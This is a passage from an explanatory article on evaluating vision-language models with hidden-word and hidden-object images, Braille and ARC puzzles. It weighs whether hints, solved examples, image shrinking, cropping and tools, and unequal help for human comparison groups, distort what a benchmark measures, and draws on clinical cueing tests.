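An evaluator could use the same design to check hints. In the fire engine example, they could edit the photograph to put the three people in uniform and keep the hint the same. The model should then say "firefighters" if it had used the hint to look at their clothes, but would still say "visitors" if it had taken the answer from the hint.

### Sorting context by who does the looking

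The kinds of context in these studies differ in whether somebody could have written the text without access to the particular picture or sound, and in whether the text helps a reader answer the question without that picture or sound.

| What the context does | Could be written without the picture or sound? | Makes the answer easier to find from text alone? | What a correct answer then supports |
|---|---|---|---|
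| Clarifies the task | Yes | No | The model can find the evidence and perceive it |
| Directs attention | No | No | The model can perceive the evidence once it knows where to look |
| Does the perceiving | No | Yes | The model can reason from a description |

For the valley photograph, telling a model that "large features of the landscape may form letters" clarifies the task, and telling it "Look at the ridges behind the houses" directs its attention. Telling it that "the first ridge has two uprights joined by a bar" removes the need to perceive the letter, because a reader who has never seen the photograph can work out from that description that it is an H.

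The sorting depends on the question as well as the text. "The two lines are equal" fully answers which line is actually longer, but it doesn't settle which one looks longer. The Doppler rule only clarifies the task in a hearing test, but in a physics exam it would supply part of the knowledge being tested. A category cue doesn't fit neatly into any row, because anyone could write it in advance but it still makes guessing easier.

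Real hints often fall between the last two kinds. The fire-engine hint is mostly an instruction to look at the people, with some description mixed in. An evaluator who uses such hints should report the model's score with the hint but no picture, alongside its score with both. Even a hint that gives away none of the answer changes what the test measures, because someone has already looked at the picture and decided what matters. If the model must find a faint crack in a photograph of a bridge, for example, working out where to look may be most of the task.

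### What solved examples can change

A solved example counts as clarifying the task because an evaluator can choose it before seeing the test picture. It shows what kind of answer to give, how long the answer should be, and which feature of the picture the question is about. But in the usual VLM design, the visual encoder processes the test picture without reference to the examples, so they can't restore letters the encoder has lost. This may be why examples made little difference to how well models read hidden words in the Turing Eye Test, and it fits their small effect on the rebus puzzles.

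Models may also give little attention to the pictures in the examples. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested seven VLMs on writing captions and found that they attended mainly to the text of the examples. In *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025), examples worked better when they contained reasoning as well as an answer, in the format the model was expected to use. In one case, matching the format added 8.7 points.

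Hou and colleagues found little benefit from examples too. When they replaced the hint with the eight most similar solved questions from the training set, the three models' scores changed by −0.7, +2.0 and +0.5 points.

Examples can help more when a model sees the evidence but answers from expectation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using pictures such as a three-legged peacock, whose legs a model counted as two. Their tasks covered counting, colour, shape, direction and position. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, 16 solved examples raised accuracy by 27.2 points on pictures that contradicted expectation and by 2.9 points on ordinary pictures. For a 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on the pictures that contradicted expectation and fell by 1.6 points on the ordinary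 ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that better formatting would have helped both kinds of picture equally. This argument is weakened by the models' nearly perfect accuracy on the ordinary pictures, which left little room to improve. The examples may also have taught the models to expect oddities, since about half of the examples showed one. In the counting task, the two larger models' accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 to 7 points, which is consistent with their having started to guess unusual numbers.

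A second experiment avoids both problems because it uses no examples. Wang and colleagues identified the visual tokens that represented the familiar thing, such as "peacock", and blocked the model from using them when it answered. Gemma-4-31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and blocking the same number of random tokens helped less. The language model must therefore have had access to the information about the legs in at least some of the pictures.

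Examples no longer helped reliably when the models were weak at the skill itself. Wang and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task with no familiar animal that could bias the answer. Giving the models sixteen examples helped at some numbers and hurt at others, including 10 and 15.

An evaluator can test what a set of examples contributed by shuffling their answers. Wang and colleagues did this with smaller models, and it made little difference. This suggests that those models had learned the format and ignored how the answers matched the pictures. In a hidden-word test, the evaluator would pair each example picture with the word from another. If the model scores as well as it did with the correct pairs, the examples have not shown it how to find letters in a landscape.

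## Is it fair to shrink, blur or crop the image?

If a model's encoder loses the letters in the valley photograph, changing the prompt won't recover them, but changing the photograph might. In the Turing Eye Test, for example, shrinking the pictures helped models read hidden words.

### Near zero at full size, near perfect in miniature

In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang tested 11 VLMs on HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes. Half of the scenes hide a word, in Latin or another script, and half hide an object such as a cat or a cathedral. The pictures measured between 512 and 1,440 pixels on a side, and the hidden shapes were strong enough for people to find. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the models:

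| What the models received | Hidden words | Hidden objects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0–1.8% | 0–5.4% |
| Follow-up question containing the answer | 0–5.4% | 0–10.7% |
| Instruction to zoom and adjust the contrast | 0–1.8% | 0–5.4% |
| Solved examples, with shrunken copies | 0–1.8% | 0–5.4% |
| Picture reduced to 32–128 pixels | 91–100% | 91–100% |

Nearly all the models answered that the word or object wasn't there even when the follow-up question named it, so their failures probably weren't due to a missing cue.

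Li and colleagues chose 32 to 128 pixels after testing five models on one picture, which hides "New York". All five read the hidden words within that range, and none did at larger sizes. Darkening the picture and raising its contrast didn't help any of them. The paper gives no rule for choosing a size within the range. If some pictures were tested at more than one size, extra attempts account for part of the 91% to 100%.

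### Why less detail can help

Suppose a picture is 1,024 pixels wide, a hidden letter is 300 pixels wide, and the encoder uses patches of 16 pixels. The letter stretches across about 19 patches, each showing a bit of roof or a few leaves. If the evaluator shrinks the picture to 64 pixels wide, the letter becomes about 19 pixels wide and nearly fits in one patch. Shrinking also averages neighbouring pixels, which removes most of the roof tiles and leaves.

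Removing detail can be enough by itself to raise a model's score. LLaVA-1.5 enlarges a thumbnail to its fixed input size before encoding it, so the letter covers as many patches as it did in the original image. Shrinking the images still raised its HC-Bench score from zero to 91% on words and 98% on objects.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that repetitive visual tokens obscure the hidden content. They counted about 1,000 nearly identical tokens in a full-size picture and about 10 in a shrunken one. This count is weak evidence, because shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 64 pixels per side cuts the number of patches from 4,096 to 16, so the number of repeats has to fall too.

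### Several scales at once

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Some backgrounds were generated scenes and others were noise, such as stripes or dots. For each picture, their method makes three extra copies in two steps:

1. A filter removes fine detail. The strongest setting keeps only patterns that repeat at most six times across the picture. The other two settings allow about 12 and 25 repeats.
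2. The software shrinks the filtered copies to 100, 200 and 400 pixels and places each on a white canvas of the original size.

A single request contains the original, all three copies and a note that they show the same hidden character. The model gives one answer.

| Model | Scenes, original only | Scenes, with copies | Noise, original only | Noise, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4% | 82.4% | 20.0% | 88.6% |
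| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8% | 77.2% | 16.7% | 87.3% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9% | 69.8% | 28.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 56.6% | 25.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 50.2% | 9.3% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 41.9% | 1.2% | 58.6% |

Over both backgrounds, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. Asking the models to imagine squinting or standing further away made almost no difference.

Shrinking and filtering both help, mostly on large characters. Qwen3-VL-8B read 77.2% of the large characters with both steps, compared with 31.8% with shrinking alone and 42.8% with filtering alone. When the model saw only the original image, it read 48.7% of the small characters against noise but 0.6% of the large ones, as one would expect if it struggles to join shapes across many patches.

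The best copy depends on the size of the character. Here are Qwen3-VL-8B's scores when it received the original and only some of the copies:

| Copies added | Large characters | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 76.1% | 65.4% | 47.0% |
| 200 pixels | 54.3% | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| 400 pixels | 15.1% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| All three | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

An evaluator who sends only one copy therefore has to know roughly how large the hidden character is. Otherwise, the model may score low because the evaluator chose a poor scale.

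Newer models seem to have the same problem with full-size images. In GestaltBench, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognised 2.0% of hidden words, 0.9% of hidden phrases and 1.4% of hidden animals. The older GPT-5.1 recognised more words (4.3%) and phrases (11.4%). Pu and colleagues didn't try smaller copies of the images, and neither they nor Tu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the strongest current models still need this help.

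### What people do with the same pictures

Tu and colleagues also gave the task to ten people. With no time limit, they read 99.0% of the characters in scenes and 99.5% of those in noise. All ten squinted and moved back from the picture without being asked. When the same people saw each picture for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60.0%.

Tu and colleagues conclude that adjusting the view is important to how people read these pictures. That is plausible, but seeing a picture for only one second also leaves people less time for everything else, including a second look. Showing people the shrunken copies for one second would help separate the two effects. Even with one second, people scored about twice as high as any model given only the original, so the lack of a second view probably explains only part of the difference.

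### Who should choose the view?

The case for changing the picture is that people can change their own view of it and most tested models can't. Someone who steps back from half a metre to five metres makes the image on the retina about ten times smaller, which matches the smallest copy in SMSP. A model given only one full-size picture can't shrink its view this way.

The software may resize a picture even if the evaluator submits it at full size, so full size isn't a neutral choice either. An evaluator who picked OpenAI's low-detail setting to save money might accidentally raise a model's score on hidden words.

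On the other hand, a person who steps back has decided to try another view, whereas an evaluator who shrinks the picture makes that decision for the model, usually knowing that the picture hides something large. Like a hint about hidden writing, this matters little if the test is about reading distorted letters, but it matters a lot if the model must pick out the few images that need a second look.

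Cropping an image usually gives the model more help than shrinking it. A tester can shrink every picture in a test to 64 pixels without looking at any of them, but must find the letters in the valley photograph before cropping around them, so the crop is closer to a hint about where to look.

Some processing goes further and does the perceiving for the model. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to turn a scene into a plain grey picture of the shape hidden in it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised 6.3% of hidden animals and objects in the original scenes and 60.2% in the grey pictures. This could be very useful for content moderation. But the higher score shows little more about Qwen than that it can name a fairly clean silhouette, because the small network had already separated the shape from the scene.

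### One view, or the best of seven

Later studies of HC-Bench got very different results from shrinking, even with the same question. In this table the first figure in each pair is for objects and the second for words:

| Study and model | Full size | Shrunk | Seven processed views |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SemVink*, Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.6% / 1.8% | 96.4% / 100% | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6% / 3.6% | 28.6% / 50.0% | 3.6% / 3.6%, one voted answer |
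| Chen and Soydaner, Qwen2-VL-2B | 28.6% / 5.4% | 0% / 5.4% | 100% / 96.4%, any view correct |

The shrunken pictures in both later studies were 64 pixels wide or long. Liu and colleagues also tried four other sizes between 32 and 128 pixels, but scores at those sizes never exceeded 57.1% on words or 28.6% on objects with this question. They left out words in non-Latin scripts and used automatic marking, which could reject "a cathedral" when the key said "Cologne cathedral". This marking might explain some of the difference on objects, but it doesn't explain the difference on words, where *SemVink* also required an exact match.

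Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, suggest that a 64-pixel picture contains too little information for their smaller model's encoder. Their seven views were the original, a smoothed version and five others that changed the contrast, traced edges or separated light areas from dark. They asked about each view separately and counted a picture as solved if any answer was right, so the 98.2% overall score is a form of pass@7. It would be fairer to compare that score with one based on seven answers about the original picture, because their 17.0% for the original comes from a single view.

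Liu and colleagues measured how much this scoring rule can matter. On their own set of hidden animals and objects, the model gave the right answer on at least one of seven views for 45.1% of the pictures, but its most common answer was right for only 19.4%. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain most of the difference, since the questions were open-ended. For about a quarter of the pictures, the model gave the right answer on some view but it wasn't the most common answer, so the evaluator needed the answer key to find it.

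More views did not always raise the score. On hidden words, a single copy shrunk to 40 pixels wide scored 53.6%. The seven views, none of which was shrunken, scored 43.0% even when a right answer on any one of them counted.

A fixed set of copies with one final answer, as in SMSP, is easier to defend because the model has to combine the views itself and every picture gets the same treatment. The set still reflects some of the evaluator's knowledge, because Tu and colleagues tuned the strongest and weakest settings on pictures with very large and very small characters. The same settings also worked well on two other datasets of hidden patterns.

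The set should include the original picture along with the altered copies. On three tests of ordinary visual questions, Qwen3-VL-8B stayed within three points of its usual scores when it received both. With the copies alone, its score on one of the tests fell from 71.0% to 25.5%. Including the original therefore lets an evaluator use the same set for a whole benchmark without first identifying which pictures hide something.

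### Models that adjust the picture themselves

Giving the model its own image tools mostly answers the objection that the evaluator has solved part of the task. In *Learning to Read Braille*, Jangra, Gawane and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 259 photographs of Braille. Of these, 215 showed Grade 1 Braille, which mostly spells words letter by letter, and 44 showed Grade 2, which also uses contractions, such as "c" alone for "can". Only exact transcriptions counted as correct.

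| Model | Tools | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 62.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 88.4% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 54.0% | 11.4% |

The logs show that Claude usually enlarged the photograph, often cropped it to a few Braille cells at a time, and filtered it when the dots were unclear. One processed view was enough for 119 photographs, but some pages took up to 62 tool calls. No tool produced a Braille character, so Claude read the dots itself. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote and ran its own code, which makes it harder to tell how much of the reading the model did itself.

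Tools didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol with Grade 2 braille. Jangra and colleagues suggest that cropping and enlarging make the dots easier to see but don't help interpret contractions that depend on context. The Grade 2 texts were also about six times as long, which left more room for mistakes. The tools were slow and fairly expensive, at about three minutes and 50 to 60 cents per photograph. GPT-6.1 Sol got more than half of the Grade 1 texts right without tools, so a newer model may no longer need help that an older one depended on.

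Many zoom tools can only magnify, which suits Braille, but hidden words call for a more distant view. The tool in *MuSEAgent* (2026) accepts only zoom factors above 1, and the one in *ViRA* (2026) cuts every crop from the full-resolution original. A model with either tool can inspect a single roof tile in the valley photograph but can't shrink the whole scene. The software that Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol used on Braille can run general image commands, including shrinking, but Jangra and colleagues didn't test it on hidden words.

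In *Less Detail, Better Answers* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 models choose tools such as cropping, blurring and guide lines, but the system always reduces the picture to at most 80 pixels before the final answer. In one example, a model read the number 73 in a pattern of dots as 18 at 500 by 400 pixels, but read it correctly at 80 by 64. The paper compares the system with older models such as GPT-4o on general benchmarks, so those results don't show how much the shrinking contributed.

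A model can answer wrongly even when it has a suitable view. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Gemini Flash models tools for drawing, cropping and, in one of two tasks, blurring. Their prompt recommended a sequence of tools for each type of question, so the models weren't choosing freely. When asked whether a line was straight, a model would usually draw a straight reference line in the right place and crop the picture around both. It then often reported that the tested line was straight, even when it clearly curved away from the reference. An evaluator who saw only the final answer might wrongly conclude that the model needed a better view.

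### What a success in miniature supports

Suppose a model describes only a village in the full-size valley photograph but reads "hope" when the photograph is shrunk to 64 pixels. The model can evidently recognize the letters, and the shapes in the photograph are clear enough to read at some scale. As in the Turing Eye Test, the failure is specific to the larger picture, and the result doesn't show which part of the model caused it or whether the model would have shrunk the photograph on its own.

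The model may also have guessed some letters instead of reading them all. Liu and colleagues replaced 25 hidden words with anagrams in the same font. Accuracy fell by 34.8 points with a 40-pixel copy and by 23.2 points with the copies from SMSP. Rearranging the letters also changes the overall shape, so guessing may not explain the whole drop. But a model that makes out "H", "P" and "E" can easily fill in "hope", but not "phoe". Hidden strings that aren't words would give a stricter test.

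Shrunken pictures can also lead a model to report things that aren't there. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name a hidden animal or object, or to answer "none". With 40-pixel copies, it named something in 10.5% of 10,000 ordinary photographs. When hidden shapes were very faint, it correctly named only 0.7% of them. The prompt began with a statement that the image contained a hidden pattern, which probably encouraged false reports. Running the same prompt on the full-size photographs would show how many of these false reports came from the shrinking.

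## Did the people in the comparison get the same help?

Benchmarks often print a human score beside the models' scores, but the difference can reflect unequal help as well as ability. Suppose that before people look at the valley photograph, they are told it hides a word, while a model gets only the question "What is in this picture?" If 90% of the people answer "hope" and the model never does, some of that difference comes from the hint. Unequal help can also favour the model, for example when it gets five attempts and each person gets one.

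### Fair comparisons between different minds

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should compare machines with people as carefully as psychologists compare infants with adults. Babies who drop their toys may understand gravity and just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

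Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract doesn't explain the whole difference.

Firestone draws three rules from studies of image classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to a picture:

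- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a classifier call it a dog, although people notice nothing. But the human eye loses fine detail before the brain can use it. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers, only changes with visibly doglike features still fooled them, and people who saw the pictures briefly also said "dog".
- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", but they can answer only from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.
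- Adapt the task to each. People recognise objects in smaller and smaller crops until their accuracy suddenly collapses, whereas classifiers declined gradually on the same crops. But researchers had picked those crops for people. On crops picked for classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

Under the last rule, conditions can be fair without being identical. For example, a person can step back from the valley photograph, so it might be fair to give a model a smaller copy.

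Firestone also notes that image benchmarks often give a classifier credit if the right label is among its top few, while people usually give only one label. If two people look at Michelangelo's *David* and one says "man" while the other says "marble", their vision may not differ, since each might have given the other's answer second.

A gap that remains under fair conditions is better evidence of a real difference. Firestone's example is a study in which nine networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All stayed at or near chance, though they could learn other relations, such as whether two shapes touched. Limited eyesight or a restricted list of labels couldn't explain this. On one of these same-different problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. These networks date from 2018 and are much simpler than today's VLMs,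 so the result itself is weak evidence about current models.

### When examples reversed the result

A study of nested grammar shows how much preparation can matter. In a sentence like "The dogs that the boy near the gates feeds are hungry", a reader must match "feeds" with "boy" and "are" with "dogs", and ignore "gates". Millière and Rathkopf report that Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models.

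The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. He added a few examples to the models' prompts to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the participants had faced.

Besides explaining the task, the examples may have taught the models something about it. But the participants' training could have done the same, so the second comparison is still fairer than the first.

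Giving people and models the same materials doesn't always make the conditions equal. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when testers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did poorly without a tool for running code. People must also track positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. The two groups disagree about whether counting is part of the ability being tested.

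Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that such extra demands generally hurt weaker models more. They tested 13 open models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, on four abilities. For each ability they compared two methods:

| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the given answers |
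| Resisting an intuitive but wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the right and intuitive answers |
| Predicting a word | Answer a question about the next word | Read off the word's probability |
| Recognising good grammar | Say which sentence is correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

The difference between methods was generally smaller in larger models, and this trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting intuitive answers. The difference also shrank during the training of one model, which showed its abilities earlier under the less demanding methods.

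Guessing could explain part of this for the first two abilities. A model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will rarely write it without one, so a weak model would show a difference between the methods anyway. But this explanation doesn't work for grammar, where both methods had a 50% chance level, or for word prediction, where Hu and Frank compared probabilities rather than counting correct answers.

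Hu and Frank stress that reducing these demands doesn't necessarily make a test more lenient. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the sum in a story adds a reading task. Removing the story gives a purer measure of arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a clearer question about the valley photograph can improve a test of reading hidden letters without making the letters easier to see.

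### The case for comparing without help

One objection to equalising the help is that it hides a real difference, since people often manage without hints. Tu and colleagues' ten participants, for example, squinted and moved back without being told. A model that needs someone else to shrink the picture lacks this useful habit.

This objection is a good reason to test both people and models with and without the help. Suppose the results for the valley photograph and similar pictures looked like this:

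| | No hint | Told that the picture hides a word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 95% |
| Model | 10% | 80% |

The gap is 80 points when neither people nor the model get the hint, and 15 points when both do. The 80-point gap matters for screening images for concealed messages, and the 15-point gap for testing whether the model can read letters formed by hills. The gap would be 85 points if the evaluator gave the hint only to people, and 10 if only the model got it.

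Firestone accepts that needing different conditions is a difference, but considers it less important than a difference in the underlying process. That seems right for someone studying how vision works, though the need for help could matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

The objection also assumes that people succeed without help, which evaluators don't always check. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer questions from nine existing AI benchmarks. On average, participants agreed with the answer key 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognising supportive comments, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly below the 50% chance level. They gave one comment labelled "unsupportive" in the key an average rating of 69.4 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

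People probably agree more about what is in a picture than about the written social situations, moral judgements and humour in these benchmarks. The participants also used sliders instead of the usual multiple choice. But the study shows why an evaluator shouldn't assume that people would score 100% just because an answer key exists.

Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for tests of whether AI is humanlike:

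- Compare models with actual people, and test enough of them.
- Compare the full spread of people's answers, because a majority vote hides disagreement.
- Record how strongly each person leans towards an answer and how uncertain they are.
- Base the tasks on a theory of the ability being tested.
- Use richer tasks that resemble real situations.

They accept that this advice may not apply in the same way to tests that aim for the best possible performance. But they also distinguish an ambiguous picture from an ambiguous question, so the advice is still useful for hidden pictures. If half the people answer "village" for the valley photograph, they may have failed to see the word, or they may have thought the question was about the scenery. An evaluator who doesn't find out which could mistake a poorly worded question for a limit of human vision.

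### People need cues too

Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against comparing machines with an inflated view of human ability. The experiment in *MooneyMaker* helps avoid this mistake because it used pictures that people find hard to recognise without help.

Thirty students each saw 54 black and white images made from photographs of objects, scenes and faces. Each image appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the students then typed one or two words for what they had seen. Next, they watched each image fade into its original photograph and back, twice. Finally, they saw all the black and white images again in a new order and again typed what they had seen.

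After the students saw the original photographs, their answers improved for all five methods of making the images. They improved most for two methods designed to disrupt the edges in the photograph. But even then, the students interpreted these images less well than they had interpreted the others before any help. The task remained difficult even with a full photograph, which is much stronger help than a category cue.

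The scores measure how close an answer was in meaning to the label, so they aren't percentages of images recognised. For a picture of a waterfall, one student's answer changed from "plants", which scored 0.35, to "river", which scored 0.57, and only "waterfall" would have scored 1. All 30 students saw the photographs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of a second look at the images. Some students may also have remembered a photograph and matched it to a familiar arrangement of patches.

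People also received help with the scoring. The researchers accepted an alternative label, such as "logs" for "wood", when at least six identical answers clearly fitted the picture. They let the students answer in German when they couldn't think of an English word. Both choices are sensible, but a model marked strictly against the original English labels would be at a disadvantage.

To compare a model fairly with these students, an evaluator could test it on the black and white images, show it each image with its photograph, and then test it again with those pairs still in its context. Comparing the students' second scores with the model's first scores would mix the effect of seeing the photographs with any difference in vision.

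### Two, three or 8,000 attempts

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made from small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles test reasoning more than perception, but the records of people's attempts are unusually detailed.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on 800 ARC puzzles, with about ten people per puzzle. Everyone watched animated instructions, solved a practice puzzle and passed a quiz about the rules. They then had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. For most of the study, the software also stopped them from submitting the same wrong grid twice.

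On the 400 harder puzzles, people solved 47.8% on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. LeGris and colleagues list scores on the same set for a system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Depending on which numbers someone compares, the human lead is anywhere from 6 to 26 points:

| Attempts compared | People | GPT-4o system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for people, two for the system | 47.8% | 42.0% | 5.8 points |
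| One each | 47.8% | 38.5% | 9.3 points |
| Two each | 60.2% | 42.0% | 18.2 points |
| Three for people, one for the system | 64.2% | 38.5% | 25.7 points |

Even with two attempts each, the system and the people used them differently. The system wrote about 8,000 programs per puzzle and submitted the answers that won a vote among them, so it had generated many possible answers before its first official attempt. People could also try out ideas before submitting, and they spent nearly seven minutes per attempt on average. But after learning that an answer was wrong, people could rethink the rule, while the system apparently just submitted the next answer in its vote.

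Unequal feedback can also favour models. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), people and models picked out abstract shapes from descriptions. The models received the correct answer for every earlier round. People who were new to the game learned only whether they had chosen correctly, so after a mistake they still didn't know which shape was right.

Showing that somebody can solve a puzzle is also very different from showing that most people can. For 98.8% of the harder ARC puzzles, at least one of about ten people found the solution, with up to three attempts each. A fair comparison with that figure would give one model around 30 attempts, or ten different models up to three attempts each. The average person's score of 47.8% is a better match for a model's single-attempt score.

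Missing data also make the human score less certain. Of the 946 people who worked on the harder puzzles, 242 left before finishing. Counting every puzzle they skipped as failed would lower the three-attempt score from 64.2% to 55.9%, while counting every one as solved would raise it to 68.9%. This 13-point range is about as large as the gain from a second attempt.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, avoided the problem of unequal attempts by counting one attempt for everyone. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles, and earlier data from people who had seen the puzzles as pictures. People solved 73%. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better or far worse, depending on how it received the grids:

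| Form of the puzzle | o3 | o3 with tools for running code |
|---|---|---|
| Grids written as numbers | 77.1% | 75.6% |
| Grids shown as pictures | 5.6% | 29.2% |

Here the form of the input mattered far more than a second or third attempt did on ARC. The score for written grids is weak evidence about vision, because the numbers already give the exact position and colour of every square. The picture version is closer to what people did, though people drew their answers with an editing tool while o3 had to write a grid of numbers.

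That last step may have hidden some of o3's ability. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words. With pictures and tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. With numbers and tools, its correct grids instead overstated how often it found the intended rule. About 27% of them came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules people gave for correct grids. These models are from 2025, so newer ones may do much better with pictures.

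### How clinicians count cued answers

Doctors and psychologists have long faced a similar scoring problem. In the Boston Naming Test, a patient names up to 60 line drawings, and the examiner can give cues when the patient gets stuck. *Neuropsychological Tests in Post-operative Cognitive Dysfunction* describes a record that separately lists unaided answers, the number of cues given, and correct answers after each kind of cue.

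A semantic cue gives information about meaning and resembles the category cues that evaluators give to models. In *Neural correlates of lexical-semantic memory*, for example, examiners could tell a patient who didn't recognise an elephant that it was a kind of animal. A phonemic cue gives away part of the answer by supplying the beginning of the word, such as "os" for "ostrich".

The main score doesn't always separate these answers. In the elephant example, the total included both unaided answers and answers after a semantic cue. A Chinese version described in *Culture Effects on the Chinese Version Boston Naming Test Performance* also gives a point for either, but records them as separate scores. If the semantic cue fails, the patient chooses from several names, and a correct choice earns no point.

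Correct answers given after a semantic cue probably count because the test measures word finding. If a patient mistakes a drawing for something else, a hint about its meaning corrects the visual error, so the examiner can still test whether the patient can find the name. In a test of vision, the same hint would help with the ability being tested.

A memory test, the Free and Cued Selective Reminding Test, uses category cues to work out why a patient can't remember something. Selingardi, Friedlaender and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of Free and Cued Selective Reminding Test with Immediate Recall*, describe the procedure:

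1. The patient studies 16 words or pictures, four at a time, and identifies each from its category. "Fruit", for example, would go with grapes.
2. The examiner removes the card and asks for the four items again by category. If the patient misses one, the examiner shows the card again.
3. The patient then tries three times to recall all 16 items unaided. After each try, the examiner gives the category for every missing item.

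Free recall counts the unaided answers over the three tries, so the highest possible score is 48. Total recall also includes the cued answers. A third measure, called cue efficiency in *Review of brief cognitive tests for patients with suspected dementia*, is

cue efficiency = correct answers after a cue ÷ number of cues given

Two invented patients show why clinicians use all three:

| | Free recall | Cues given | Correct after a cue | Total recall | Cue efficiency |
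|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 | 28 | 24 | 44 | 86% |
| Patient B | 20 | 28 | 7 | 27 | 25% |

The two patients recall equally few words without help. But patient A evidently still has most of the words in memory and can't retrieve them unaided, while patient B seems to have lost many of them. *Exploring anterograde memory* sorts patients by this logic. Those with low free recall but normal total recall have a retrieval problem. Those with low total recall have a storage problem and may also have a retrieval problem.

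Evidence from the brain gives this distinction some support. In one study that Selingardi and colleagues reviewed, free recall began to decline at an earlier stage of Alzheimer's damage than total recall did. Another found that cues helped patients with frontotemporal dementia more than patients with Alzheimer's disease. But the test's accuracy varied widely across studies, which used different scores, cutoffs and groups of patients. It correctly identified between 54% and 98% of affected patients and between 39% and 100% of unaffected people.

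Clinicians also compare patients with healthy people who took the same test. In *Auditory naming is impaired in posterior cortical atrophy and early-onset Alzheimer’s disease*, patients had two seconds to name each item, then extra time, then a phonemic cue. Every group of patients improved with more time and again with the cue. The patients knew more words than their quick answers suggested, but even with the extra time, their average scores were below the first percentile for their age and education.

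Not every clinical study gives patients and healthy participants the same help. In *A culturally grounded Arabic naming task*, people with language problems after a stroke received cues in a fixed order and with fixed wording. The healthy participants took the test once, without cues, so their scores can be fairly compared with the patients' unaided answers but not with the cued ones.

### What carries over to AI models

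Clinicians report unaided and cued answers separately, and this would work just as well for models. So would measuring cue efficiency, the share of unaided failures that a cue corrects. In the invented results for hidden words, the hint corrected 70 of the model's 90 failures (78%) and 5 of people's 10 (50%). These percentages are a better comparison than the raw gains of 70 and 5 points, because people had much less room to improve.

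But a failed category cue means something different in a perception test. In the reminding test, the examiner first checks that the patient has seen and identified the grapes, so a later failure with the cue "fruit" suggests that the memory is gone. Nobody has checked that a model registered the letters in the valley photograph. If it fails after a hint about a hidden word, the encoder may have lost the letters, or the model may have them but be unable to combine them into a word.

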